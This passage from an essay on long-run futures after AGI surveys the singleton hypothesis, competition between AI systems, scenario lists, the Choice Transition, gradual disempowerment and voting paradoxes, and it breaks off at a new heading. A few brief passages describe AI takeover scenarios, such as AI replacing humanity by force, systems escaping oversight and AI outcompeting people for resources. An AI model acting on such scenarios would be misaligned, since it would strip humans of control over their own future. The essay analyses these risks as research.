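### Would one power win everything?

A more familiar reason to expect few outcomes is Bostrom's 2006 singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But the trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

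AI could complete the trend if a small lead in it grew into a decisive one. Suppose that one developer's AI is four times as capable as another's, on some scale where this makes sense, and that both developers use their AI to improve it. There are three cases, which correspond roughly to the three urns:

- If progress is proportional to capability, both improve by the same percentage and the ratio stays at four to one.
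- If progress rises with the square of capability, the leader makes sixteen times as much progress from a base only four times as large, and pulls away.
- If progress rises with the square root of capability, the leader makes only twice as much progress, and the ratio shrinks towards one.

Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, expects something like the last case. An AI could improve itself until it dominated everyone only if returns to intelligence didn't diminish, and most real-world returns seem to diminish. This is a general impression, not a measurement of AI research. A leader would also need to pull away only for long enough to disarm its rivals.

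Rivals could join forces against a leading power. Beren notes that it takes far more power to outmatch all rivals together than to outmatch any one of them. A country with 40% of the world's military strength might be stronger than any other country, but it would still be weaker than the rest of the world combined.

Even if the singleton hypothesis is true, it implies only that the world will have a single decision-maker at the top. Almost any kind of society could exist under a singleton, because a singleton could have almost any goals.

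### What competition would select

If nobody takes over, competition might narrow the possible outcomes. In the essay "Meditations on Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander worries that enough competition wears away every value that doesn't help its holder compete. If so, the first AI systems would all end up as identical maximisers of power and resources, whatever values they started with.

Beren replies that fierce competition in nature has not had this effect. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. One reason is that no organism can be best at everything, because energy spent on one ability isn't available for another. Another is frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, so its advantage shrinks.

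Frequency-dependent selection works like the urn with the 1 − *x* rule, which has only one outcome. An ocean may contain ten thousand species of plankton, but if every ocean ends up that way, there is only one kind of ocean. So if Beren is right, the long-run future might be varied inside and still be the only one possible, though it wouldn't be one of the extremes.

Beren also thinks competing AI systems might develop values that people would recognise. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, and many animals show something like affection, play and anger at cheats. But this depends on AI systems having roughly equal power, repeated dealings with one another, chances to gain from trade, and no way to calculate exactly when betrayal pays, and they may not meet these conditions. The last one matters because rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are useful shortcuts for minds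 that can't make that calculation. AI systems that could merge, or read one another's thoughts, might have little need for such values.

A reader disputes the conclusion in a comment on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a copy of the talk posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader argues that friendship, love and liberalism would not win after AGI, partly because AI systems can copy themselves and merge. This objection seems strong, because the animals that evolved affection could not copy themselves or merge, so they are weak evidence about minds that can.

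The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, accepts that AI workers will eventually outcompete human ones at nearly everything, but points out that this doesn't mean human values will lose. When a parent hires a security guard to protect a child, the guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. AI systems might similarly compete on behalf of people who could never compete themselves.

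Carlsmith separates two ways competition could still destroy what people value. In one, all sides end up worse off than they needed to be. Rival powers might race to settle the universe and use up most of its resources on the way, although each would prefer a slower race. Everyone has a reason to agree to stop, so better ways to make binding agreements might solve the problem.

In the other, bad values compete better than good ones. Carlsmith traces the opposite view, the strategy-stealing assumption, to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, a kind agent can copy whatever a ruthless one does to gain resources, and differ only in how it uses them at the end. A person who wants to create happy beings would act just like an AI that wants to make paperclips until both had finished gathering resources.

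Carlsmith's main counterexample is "locusts", beings that want only to spread and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Even the paperclip AI wouldn't do this, because it would lose the material for its paperclips. The locusts wouldn't agree to stop, because they want to burn galaxies.

If whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it, a 1% advantage in speed could be enough for locusts to take nearly everything. Suppose one civilisation spreads at 90% of the speed of light, and locusts set out a thousand years later at 90.9%. The locusts would catch up about 101,000 years after the first civilisation set out, when both had travelled a little less than the width of the Milky Way. They would reach the Andromeda galaxy about 26,000 years ahead, and their lead would keep growing with distance. But if everyone can reach the same top speed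 without burning galaxies, burning them would give the locusts no advantage.

Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages of good values. Good agents might refuse to lie or steal, and they might have to protect fragile human bodies. Tyranny might also prove more competitive than liberal democracy, and he thinks a century or so of evidence is too little to rule this out. One reader who replied to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. The reader thought serious precautions would be necessary if attackers have too much of an advantage in space.

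If strategy-stealing works perfectly, competition roughly preserves the initial mixture of values, which could be anything, so many outcomes are possible. If it fails badly enough, the most ruthless values win from almost any starting point, which leaves one outcome. A few distinct outcomes would require something in between, such as several value systems that each become unbeatable once they are common enough.

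Carlsmith also gave a version of this talk at a workshop on civilisation after AGI in July 2025. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the workshop, according to *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). Another speaker, Morgan MacInnes, argued that harmless-looking technologies can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that neglect their welfare. Liam Patell replied in the next talk that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which welfare survives. So the number of competitors may affect where competition leads.

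Duvenaud wrote afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He thought the best plan available amounted to asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. This is discouraging, given that he had gathered people to look for alternatives, but it isn't evidence that no good equilibrium exists. He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, and without those, nobody can count the equilibria.

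Beren gave his talk at a second workshop that December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement for a third workshop in May 2026, still listed as an open question whether any equilibria preserve human values that don't help anyone compete.

### Dividing the future in two

The simplest way to divide the future into two outcomes is by whether humanity survives. Extinction is permanent, and it is also distinct from survival because a species with very few members tends to dwindle further.

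We would learn much less about the long-run future from knowing that humanity survives. In the essay series that Forethought published in August 2025, MacAskill puts the chance that humanity avoids extinction and similar catastrophes this century at over 80%. If it does, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing the risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. On these figures, which are his own judgement, the differences among surviving futures matter 36 times as much as whether humanity survives.

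Even what counts as extinction depends partly on values. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in the same series, counts the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it. By that definition, two people could agree on every fact about a world where thinking machines had replaced humanity and still disagree about whether extinction had occurred.

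An argument addressed to animal-welfare campaigners also leaves two possible futures. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a limit or because people stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. Some campaigners are preparing for a world where AI has made cultivated meat cheap but today's laws still ban it, and on this view that world will never exist.

This argument gives good reason to doubt one particular combination of new technology and old politics. But "radically strange" covers a vast range of futures, most of which nobody has imagined. The argument also includes a case that fits neither future well, in which AI stops improving at the level of a very capable person. Nearly everyone might then lose their job, but no superintelligence would exist to remake the universe.

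### Who draws the lines?

Lists of possible futures vary widely in how many they include. They cover different periods and serve different purposes, so they needn't agree. But their categories may not match real divisions between possible futures.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has explained how it made its list of AI scenarios. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

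Each step affected the number of possible futures. If the nine questions had allowed three answers instead of two, there would have been 19,683 combinations. With all 25 factors and two answers each, there would have been more than 33 million. A world in which AI speeds up research 2.9 times counts as a "no" and one in which it speeds up research 3.1 times counts as a "yes", although the two hardly differ. CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but it thought the others were more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the total to about ten, partly to avoid overwhelming readers.

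The number ten therefore reflects readers' patience as well as the range of possible futures, which is fine for a planning exercise. The scenarios published in CFG's *The future of AI* also end around 2029 to 2032, and a world in which a few companies dominate AI in 2029 could lead to almost anything by 2329. In one ending, called an "unstable pause", competition revives and the world may come to resemble other scenarios on the list.

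The physicist Max Tegmark looks further ahead. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the twelve possibilities in his book *Life 3.0*:

- **People live alongside cyborgs and uploaded minds:** in a "libertarian utopia" that also has superintelligences and protects property rights, or in an "egalitarian utopia" that has abolished property.
- **An AI rules or watches over people:** as a "benevolent dictator", a hidden "protector god", a "gatekeeper" that only prevents rival superintelligences, or a "zookeeper" that keeps some unhappy humans.
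- **People control the AI:** as an "enslaved god".
- **AI replaces people:** by force, as "conquerors", or with their blessing, as "descendants".
- **Nobody builds superintelligence:** because of a surveillance state ("1984"), a return to a simpler way of life ("reversion") or "self-destruction" by other means.

The five headings are not Tegmark's, and another reader could group the scenarios differently. The benevolent dictator and the zookeeper are both all-powerful AIs that rule over living humans, and they differ mainly in how the humans feel about it. It is easy to imagine a case in between, where half the humans love their ruler. The enslaved god raises the opposite problem, because this one scenario covers everything from paradise to horror, depending on who controls the AI. The two utopias also seem to be opposite ends of a scale in how they treat property, since a society could abolish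 private ownership of land and keep it for everything else.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, takes its format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds that might follow from unsolved problems in computer science. Impagliazzo's worlds matched mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so which one is real is a matter of fact. Aaronson and Barak point out that they instead chose extreme cases and did not try to cover every possibility. They allow that humanity could end up in a mixture of their worlds or move from one to another.

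Two of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds rest on much the same technical assumptions. In "Futurama", AI matches the industrial revolution in scale and does much more good than harm. In "AI-Dystopia", the change is just as large but mostly brings surveillance, unemployment and inequality. They add that some people might call a future Futurama and others call the same future AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson answered that it could be Futurama, AI-Dystopia or "Singularia", their AI utopia, depending on what one thinks of life as a cyborg. So at least some of the lines between the five worlds depend as much on people's opinions of a future as on what happens in it.

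The online list *60+ Possible Futures* has more than seventy entries in eight categories, and its compiler calls it a brainstorm. Many entries describe different ways of reaching the same outcome. For example, a treaty, a surveillance state and a long terrorist campaign could each prevent AGI. Other entries describe the same kind of future under different owners, such as a world ruled by the US government's AI and one ruled by the Chinese government's, and similar entries could be added for other countries. The compiler offered to include any new scenario with at least a 0.01% chance of happening, a rule that would allow up to 10,000 mutually exclusive entries. One reader called the entries stereotypes and expected a hybrid.

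Bostrom's list is the shortest. He sorted humanity's futures into four families: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau near the present level, and "posthumanity", in which people or their successors greatly surpass present human limits. He argued that repeated collapse and plateau become less likely over long enough periods, because a civilisation in either state has to keep avoiding both extinction and a breakthrough to posthumanity.

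That gives a reason to expect gaps, and most of the other lists give no such reason. But Bostrom still had to decide where posthumanity begins. One of his sufficient conditions was a life expectancy above 500 years, so a society with a life expectancy of 490 might not qualify. Posthumanity also includes nearly all the outcomes that the other lists separate.

A category of futures is a feature of the world if something pushes nearby futures into it. Extinction meets this condition, and a surveillance state might too, if partial surveillance makes complete surveillance easier to impose. Most entries in these lists are given without such a mechanism, so the lists can help people imagine the future but can't show how many futures there are.

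### Mixtures and regions

Lists of this kind usually describe the whole world at once, but different places can have different futures. North and South Korea have very different political systems, and neither system describes the world as a whole. In Tegmark's reversion scenario, humanity lives much like the Amish, who today live in a country that builds some of the most advanced AI.

Regional differences would greatly increase the number of possible outcomes. If each of ten regions could end up in any of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, there would be 9,765,625 combinations. Counting only how many regions end up in each world, and not which ones, would still leave 1,001. Both counts assume that each region can have its own future, which is doubtful for Paperclipalypse, the world where AI causes human extinction, because an AI using all available matter would not stop at a border.

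Whether regions increase or reduce the number of outcomes therefore depends on whether one region's way of life spreads to the others. Locusts would spread everywhere they could, and a religious community that wanted only its own valley might need protection from neighbours who were expanding. If territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, a patchwork of different ways of life could last for a very long time.

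A large number of independent regions would also make the overall mixture more predictable. Suppose that each of a billion star systems had a 30% chance of becoming a free society, whatever happened in the others. There would be very many possible maps, but the share of free systems would almost certainly be very close to 30%. In practice, the star systems would not be independent. The same few founders might settle all of them, and a mistake in their plans could affect every one. The systems might then all turn out free or all turn out unfree.

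### Few outcomes or few levels of value?

Dichotomy, the claim that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or very good, could be true even if there are countless possible futures. A universe of paperclips and a universe of staples are different outcomes, but most people would consider them equally worthless. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly, in a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post, that an AI could have one goal or thousands and the result would be the same from a human point of view if none of the goals involved people or other beings living good lives.

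*No Easy Eutopia* examines how much of the range of futures in which humanity survives is close to the best. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. It values other futures by comparing them with gambles between those two. For example, a future has a value of 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is a "eutopia".

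Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, science advances safely, and hardly any animals suffer. They think even this future could miss most of the value that is possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that settles a whole galaxy could be billions of times as valuable as one that stays near the sun.

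Society could give digital minds too few rights or too many. If it treats them as property, vast numbers of them might live far worse lives than they could have. If it gives them votes, they might soon outnumber human voters and control every election, which would be a disaster in the view of anyone who thinks human values have special importance.

Theories of wellbeing that agree today could also conflict in the future. At present, money, health and education help people according to nearly every theory. But a future society might be able to fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss and have no friends, knowledge or freedom. This could be close to the best possible outcome if pleasure is all that matters, and a society of poets and scientists would then waste most of its resources. But if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, it would be wasteful to fill the universe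 with these machines.

Forethought's model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, so one very low factor makes the whole value low. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. In another of the essay's examples, five independent factors are each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Their product averages about 0.03, and even at the 99.9th percentile it is only about 0.48.

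If that figure of 0.48 counts as the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures in the model are mostly great. About 81% are less than a tenth as good as the best, and about 18% are in between. Most futures are near the bottom, and the rest become gradually rarer towards the top, with no gap dividing them into two clusters.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, but wise institutions might improve the treatment of digital minds, the use of space and the understanding of wellbeing together. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, about 13% of futures would be mostly great instead of 1.5%. The essay uses the model as an illustration, and the model is more useful for explaining how mostly great futures could be rare than for estimating how rare they are.

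The number of distinct outcomes also depends on the moral view used to value them. Forethought calls a view "easygoing" if many futures are close to the best on that view, and "fussy" if very few are. Someone who cares mainly that people can live as they wish might give the common-sense utopia 0.95. For that person, the futures could fall into two groups, one near extinction and the other near the best. But a view is very fussy if it holds that value grows in proportion to the resources put to some ideal use. On such a view, if half of the reachable galaxies stay empty, the future can be at most half as good as it might have been, however well people use the rest. So people could agree about every fact and still disagree about how many levels of value there are.

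Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views are fussy, though they admit this isn't intuitively obvious. If they are right, people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject fussy views. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that intuition may mislead here, because people who reached a future that now seems perfect would get used to it and notice how much better it could be.

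Their estimate of how narrow the target is also sets aside the possibility that people will try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. It describes how likely people would be to reach a great future while mostly pursuing other things.

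## Do human choices decide the outcome, or do larger forces?

Some of the largest changes in history happened without anyone choosing them. The paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were probably less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed far more people on the same land, so farming societies outnumbered and displaced their neighbours. The paper calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In such a future, people would not choose between the possible outcomes.

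### Who steers history?

*The Choice Transition*, a November 2024 essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who signs as Raymond D, describes history as a series of forces, each of which gave rise to the next. The best explanation of what was happening would have been physics ten billion years ago, evolution ten million years ago, and the spread of ideas ten thousand years ago. Nobody planned any of these changes. For example, people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, because they copied what seemed to work.

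People can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on a small or medium scale. They can plan a building or a vaccination campaign. But the modern world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, probably isn't what people in the 1870s hoped to leave their descendants. The essay describes three barriers to steering on a larger scale:

- **Limited understanding:** people know little about how their actions affect the long run.
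- **Low priority:** many people care mostly about the near future.
- **Poor coordination:** people who would all benefit from working together often fail to do so.

Markets, arms races and old institutions determine much of the outcome. Many people like to eat meat, for instance, and markets have turned that preference into factory farming, which many people find repugnant.

These barriers are matters of degree. People have written constitutions, abolished slavery and founded the United Nations. But Cotton-Barratt and his co-author doubt that the number or competence of supporters explains very well which such projects succeeded. All of the projects also had important consequences that nobody expected.

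The Choice Transition is the process by which deliberate steering would come to control which new forces arise. Biological evolution had no mechanism for stopping human culture from overtaking it, but after a Choice Transition, whoever was in control would see a new force coming, such as an infectious ideology, and decide whether to allow it. This would require a person, group or AI system, or a coalition of them, that had enough power, understood such forces, cared about the long run and could act coherently. Cotton-Barratt and his co-author think a Choice Transition is very likely to happen eventually and unlikely ever to reverse.

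They expect that somebody will probably choose the long-run future, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will choose it together. A democratic world republic could make the choice, but so could an immortal dictator or a coalition of AI systems.

AI could affect the transition in six ways:

1. It could help people foresee the results of their actions.
2. It could help them coordinate. Two rivals might each brief an AI negotiator on their secrets, then delete both negotiators once they had agreed on a deal.
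3. AI systems could themselves do some or all of the steering.
4. AI could concentrate power, partly because elites would no longer need workers' cooperation.
5. Competition between AI systems could leave no room for steering.
6. Automated research could make all of this happen very fast.

The fifth possibility works against the first two. A company today can pursue some values besides profit, partly because its rivals cannot expand instantly and their staff have consciences too. AI-run rivals might have neither limitation, and a company that gave up any profit for its values could go out of business. Cotton-Barratt and his co-author suspect that this would delay a Choice Transition rather than prevent it, because the competing systems would still be working for people who could eventually agree to stop competing. If too many systems escaped oversight, though, there might be nobody who could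 make that agreement.

### When competition makes the choice

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Many scholars now reject it. Historians and sociologists who studied the development of the bicycle and the aeroplane found rival designs, dead ends and disagreement about what the final product should be. Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism for his doctorate and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a February 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that scholars had been too quick to dismiss determinism.

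Dafoe observes that scholars who study events up close tend to conclude that individuals and ideas matter, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends nobody seems to control. He thinks both can be right. He imagines some scientists studying how wind ripples water, others studying the waves from thrown rocks, and an eccentric who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. It would be a mistake to dismiss the eccentric just because nobody yet knows how the Moon could move water.

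Dafoe explains the long trends by military and economic competition. He argues that any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group gains an advantage by using it, the rest must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to those who have. He is replying to an old argument against determinism, that technology only creates options and people decide whether to take them.

His main example is Japan's suppression of guns. By his account, the rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the policy lasted about two centuries. It ended after Commodore Perry arrived with an American fleet in 1853. Perry demonstrated his cannons, gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western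 industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left the country alone. It lasted that long partly because the sea made Japan hard to invade.

Japan is an unusually clear case, but Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that many countries face the same pressure. Countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger.

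Dafoe's mechanism makes it hard for many independent groups to refuse a technology, even if nearly all of them want to. If twenty countries each have a 90% chance of refusing to hand military decisions to AI, and they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refuse is only about 12%. But a single adopter forces the others to follow only if the technology gives it a real advantage. Even then, the others may be able to defend themselves without adopting it.

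*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three ways to stop this kind of pressure. A world government could ban practices that give their users a military or economic advantage, a group of states could coordinate closely enough to do the same, or defence could be so much easier than attack that nobody would need to copy their rivals. According to the paper, it is difficult to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided without at least one of these. This may be too pessimistic about the near term, since public campaigns have stopped or slowed some technologies without a world government. Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

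He is more sceptical that early choices between technologies make a lasting difference. He thinks costs and benefits usually decide which technology wins, though some people claim that electric cars could have won a century ago with more investment. In AI, researchers had some of the key ideas about neural networks long before computers were cheap enough for them to make much use of those ideas. If they hadn't, somebody probably would have come up with them soon after computing became cheap, because any doctoral student could then have run the experiments. On this view, a breakthrough can happen only within a fairly short period, and individuals have little influence over when that period begins.

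Dafoe joined DeepMind partly because he thinks a lot depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of the people making decisions. This view is consistent with his theory as long as competition sometimes leaves more than one option open. But it also suggests that very few people may make the choices that matter most.

### Losing influence without deciding to

Competition could also decide the outcome without an outside power forcing change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if no AI system tries to seize power. It focuses on whether people would keep any influence over economies, cultures and states that no longer needed them, whereas Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition.

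Its main idea is that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. In a rich country, most people can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work instead, wages will stop being the main way people get money, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

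Most governments rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. "Rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A government that had AI soldiers and was funded by taxes on AI companies might depend on its citizens even less.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argues that competition produced democracy because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and richer economies. If he is right, democracy, one of the best examples of people choosing their future, resulted at least partly from competition, and competition could undo it once educated citizens were no longer an advantage.

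Harmful ideologies have also had limits, because one that destroyed its believers would usually die out with them. If AI systems could preserve and spread ideas on their own, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for every human.

Using one of these systems to repair another can create new problems. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The policy would solve an economic problem, but it would also make keeping the government accountable more important and perhaps harder.

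Humanity could lose control to AI without anyone wanting that, even if each system does exactly what its user asks. A manager might replace staff with AI to cut costs, a general might use it to make faster decisions, and a lonely person might turn to it for company. Those who hold back risk losing to rivals who use it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two versions of the result. In the milder one, people are rich and comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers suggest ways to measure and protect human influence, but they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

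The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much of people's power comes from being useful. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. There is no example yet of a country where hardly anyone works or pays taxes.

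### The case that the future is still open

People have long predicted that technology must soon transform everything. *Making AI Inevitable* traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made bad extrapolations too. Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, informally predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

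These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend. They are weaker evidence that people can choose the future, because something can be both unpredictable and outside anyone's control, like the weather a year from now.

The same paper has a more promising argument for choice. If AGI ever does become inevitable, it argues, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Whether a change of belief could stop them depends on what each competitor wants. Suppose two developers can each pause or race, and one of them values the results as follows, with higher numbers being better:

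| This developer's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If both developers have these preferences, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. Either belief can be self-fulfilling, so persuading both that a pause is possible could change the outcome. But if racing against a paused rival is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world, then racing is better whatever the rival does, and more optimism about the rival won't lead either developer to pause. They would need an enforceable agreement or different goals.

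Jedlička argues, partly against Kulveit and colleagues, that the outcome is contingent because people would resist being displaced. He cites as one precedent the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812. He acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect, but notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ so much.

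This correction is useful but somewhat unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they explain why they might fail. Jedlička's mechanisms also don't clearly give people control over the outcome. A conflict between supporters and opponents of AI could end in a way neither side wanted. Regional differences are the conditions under which Dafoe expects competition to take effect, because a region that protects its workers may fall behind one that doesn't.

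The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different directions, and concludes that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. It also considers the objection that such cases tell us little about the modern era. Dafoe's theory would explain both points, because unusual ways of life can last a long time in isolation but not next to a stronger rival.

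Jedlička's clearest example of contingency is the width of railway tracks. Britain's early railway companies used incompatible gauges until Parliament chose a standard in the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty gauges before its Civil War, and Jedlička says it later adopted a single standard largely because the Union won. That is probably too simple, because most southern railways kept a wider gauge until 1886, more than twenty years after the war. By then they had strong commercial reasons to match their northern neighbours. Still, an independent South might have kept its own gauge, as Spain and Russia did.

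The example also shows how little a contingent event can change. The war may have influenced which gauge the United States adopted, but the country would have built a vast railway network with either one. If AI is similar, early decisions might affect which company's standards survive but have little effect on who ends up holding power.

### Chance, decision and foresight

Three claims about a historical outcome are easy to confuse: that it could have been different, that someone's decision made the difference, and that the person who decided foresaw the result.

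Moynihan (2026) writes in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* that the future depends "on chance or choice". An outcome can therefore be contingent even if no decision explains it. Suppose a company trains the same AI twice, and random differences between the runs make one copy trustworthy and the other dangerous. If the company happens to release the dangerous one, nobody chose that outcome, even though it could easily have been different.

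People can also decide an outcome without meaning to. If the Civil War did help to settle the American railway gauge, then the leaders who chose secession and war affected the railways for generations, even though they were not fighting about gauge. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament chose a gauge deliberately, which is much closer to what people mean when they hope that society will choose its future with AI.

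It can be hard to tell whether a decision made a difference. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Dafoe suggests that companies needed something like it to make AI assistants useful, so without those researchers it might have arrived perhaps two years later. The researchers may therefore have sped up the technology rather than changed its direction, though two years could matter a great deal in a crisis.

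For contingent human choices to decide the long-run future, a different outcome must be possible and a human decision must make the difference. This could happen even if the people responsible didn't foresee the result. To choose the future through collective debate, people would also need foresight.

Imperfect foresight can still improve the outcome. Suppose a society must choose between two AI policies, where the right one raises the chance of a good future by five percentage points and the wrong one lowers it by five. A society that picks correctly half the time gains nothing on average, even though each choice matters. One that picks correctly 60% of the time gains one percentage point on average. Debate is useful to the extent that it makes correct choices more likely, and Schwitzgebel's doubts about predicting the far future are a reason to think it might not do so at all.

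Dafoe explains that steering technology is difficult because someone has to identify two viable paths and foresee where each one leads. Finding even one viable path is hard enough that companies pay a great deal for the knowledge. His favourite example of what might be possible is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car so that it was ready when cars became common. But a seatbelt has one obvious purpose, while an AI policy could have interacting effects on wages, wars and elections.

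AI could eventually supply much of the missing foresight, as Cotton-Barratt and his co-author hope, but people may have to make the most important choice before they have this help. Whoever is in control after a Choice Transition may steer very well, but the struggle over who that will be takes place beforehand, while people still understand little and coordinate badly. Cotton-Barratt and his co-author would like a broad coalition to reach the transition before any single group can seize control. They think this probably isn't feasible today but may become feasible before the critical moment.

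## Can a collective debate choose between long-run futures?

Even if people could foresee where each AI policy would lead and could choose any of them, they would still have to combine their different preferences into one decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide, shows that this can go wrong even when every voter is sensible and well informed.

### How a majority can go in a circle

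Suppose a society has three options. It can ban superintelligence along with any work that might lead to it (B), build limited AI tools and nothing stronger (T), or build superintelligence (S). Three groups of equal size rank the options like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | B | T | S |
| Moderate | T | S | B |
| Ambitious | S | T | B |

T beats each of its rivals by two to one in a head-to-head vote. The moderate and ambitious groups choose it over B, and the cautious and moderate groups choose it over S.

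Now suppose the ambitious group comes to think that limited tools are the worst option. Its members might fear that powerful tools would help a reckless developer build superintelligence in secret, whereas a complete ban would at least prevent that. They now rank S first, B second and T last. B then beats T, T beats S, and S beats B, each by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each individual's ranking is consistent. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

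In a circle like this, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can decide which future wins without changing anyone's mind. If the society first votes between B and T and then puts the winner against S, S wins. If it starts with T and S, B wins, and if it starts with S and B, T wins.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that the condition that prevents majority cycles always holds when there are only two options. Reducing the ballot to two options would therefore prevent cycles, but someone would still have to pick the two, and the result would depend on that choice. Voters who would choose B over T will choose S if a campaign presents the choice as B or S.

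Voters can also gain by misrepresenting their views. If the first vote is between B and T and the cautious group votes sincerely, it ends up with S, its last choice. If it votes for T instead, T goes on to beat S. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, stated in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014), voters can sometimes gain by voting insincerely under any rule with three or more options where every option can win and no single voter dictates the result.

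These circles may not be common. With three voters and every ranking equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one, or about 6%. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports that, on the same assumption, the chance rises with more voters and options. But it also cites several researchers who argue that circles are rare in practice, probably because real preferences have more structure than random ones.

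### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

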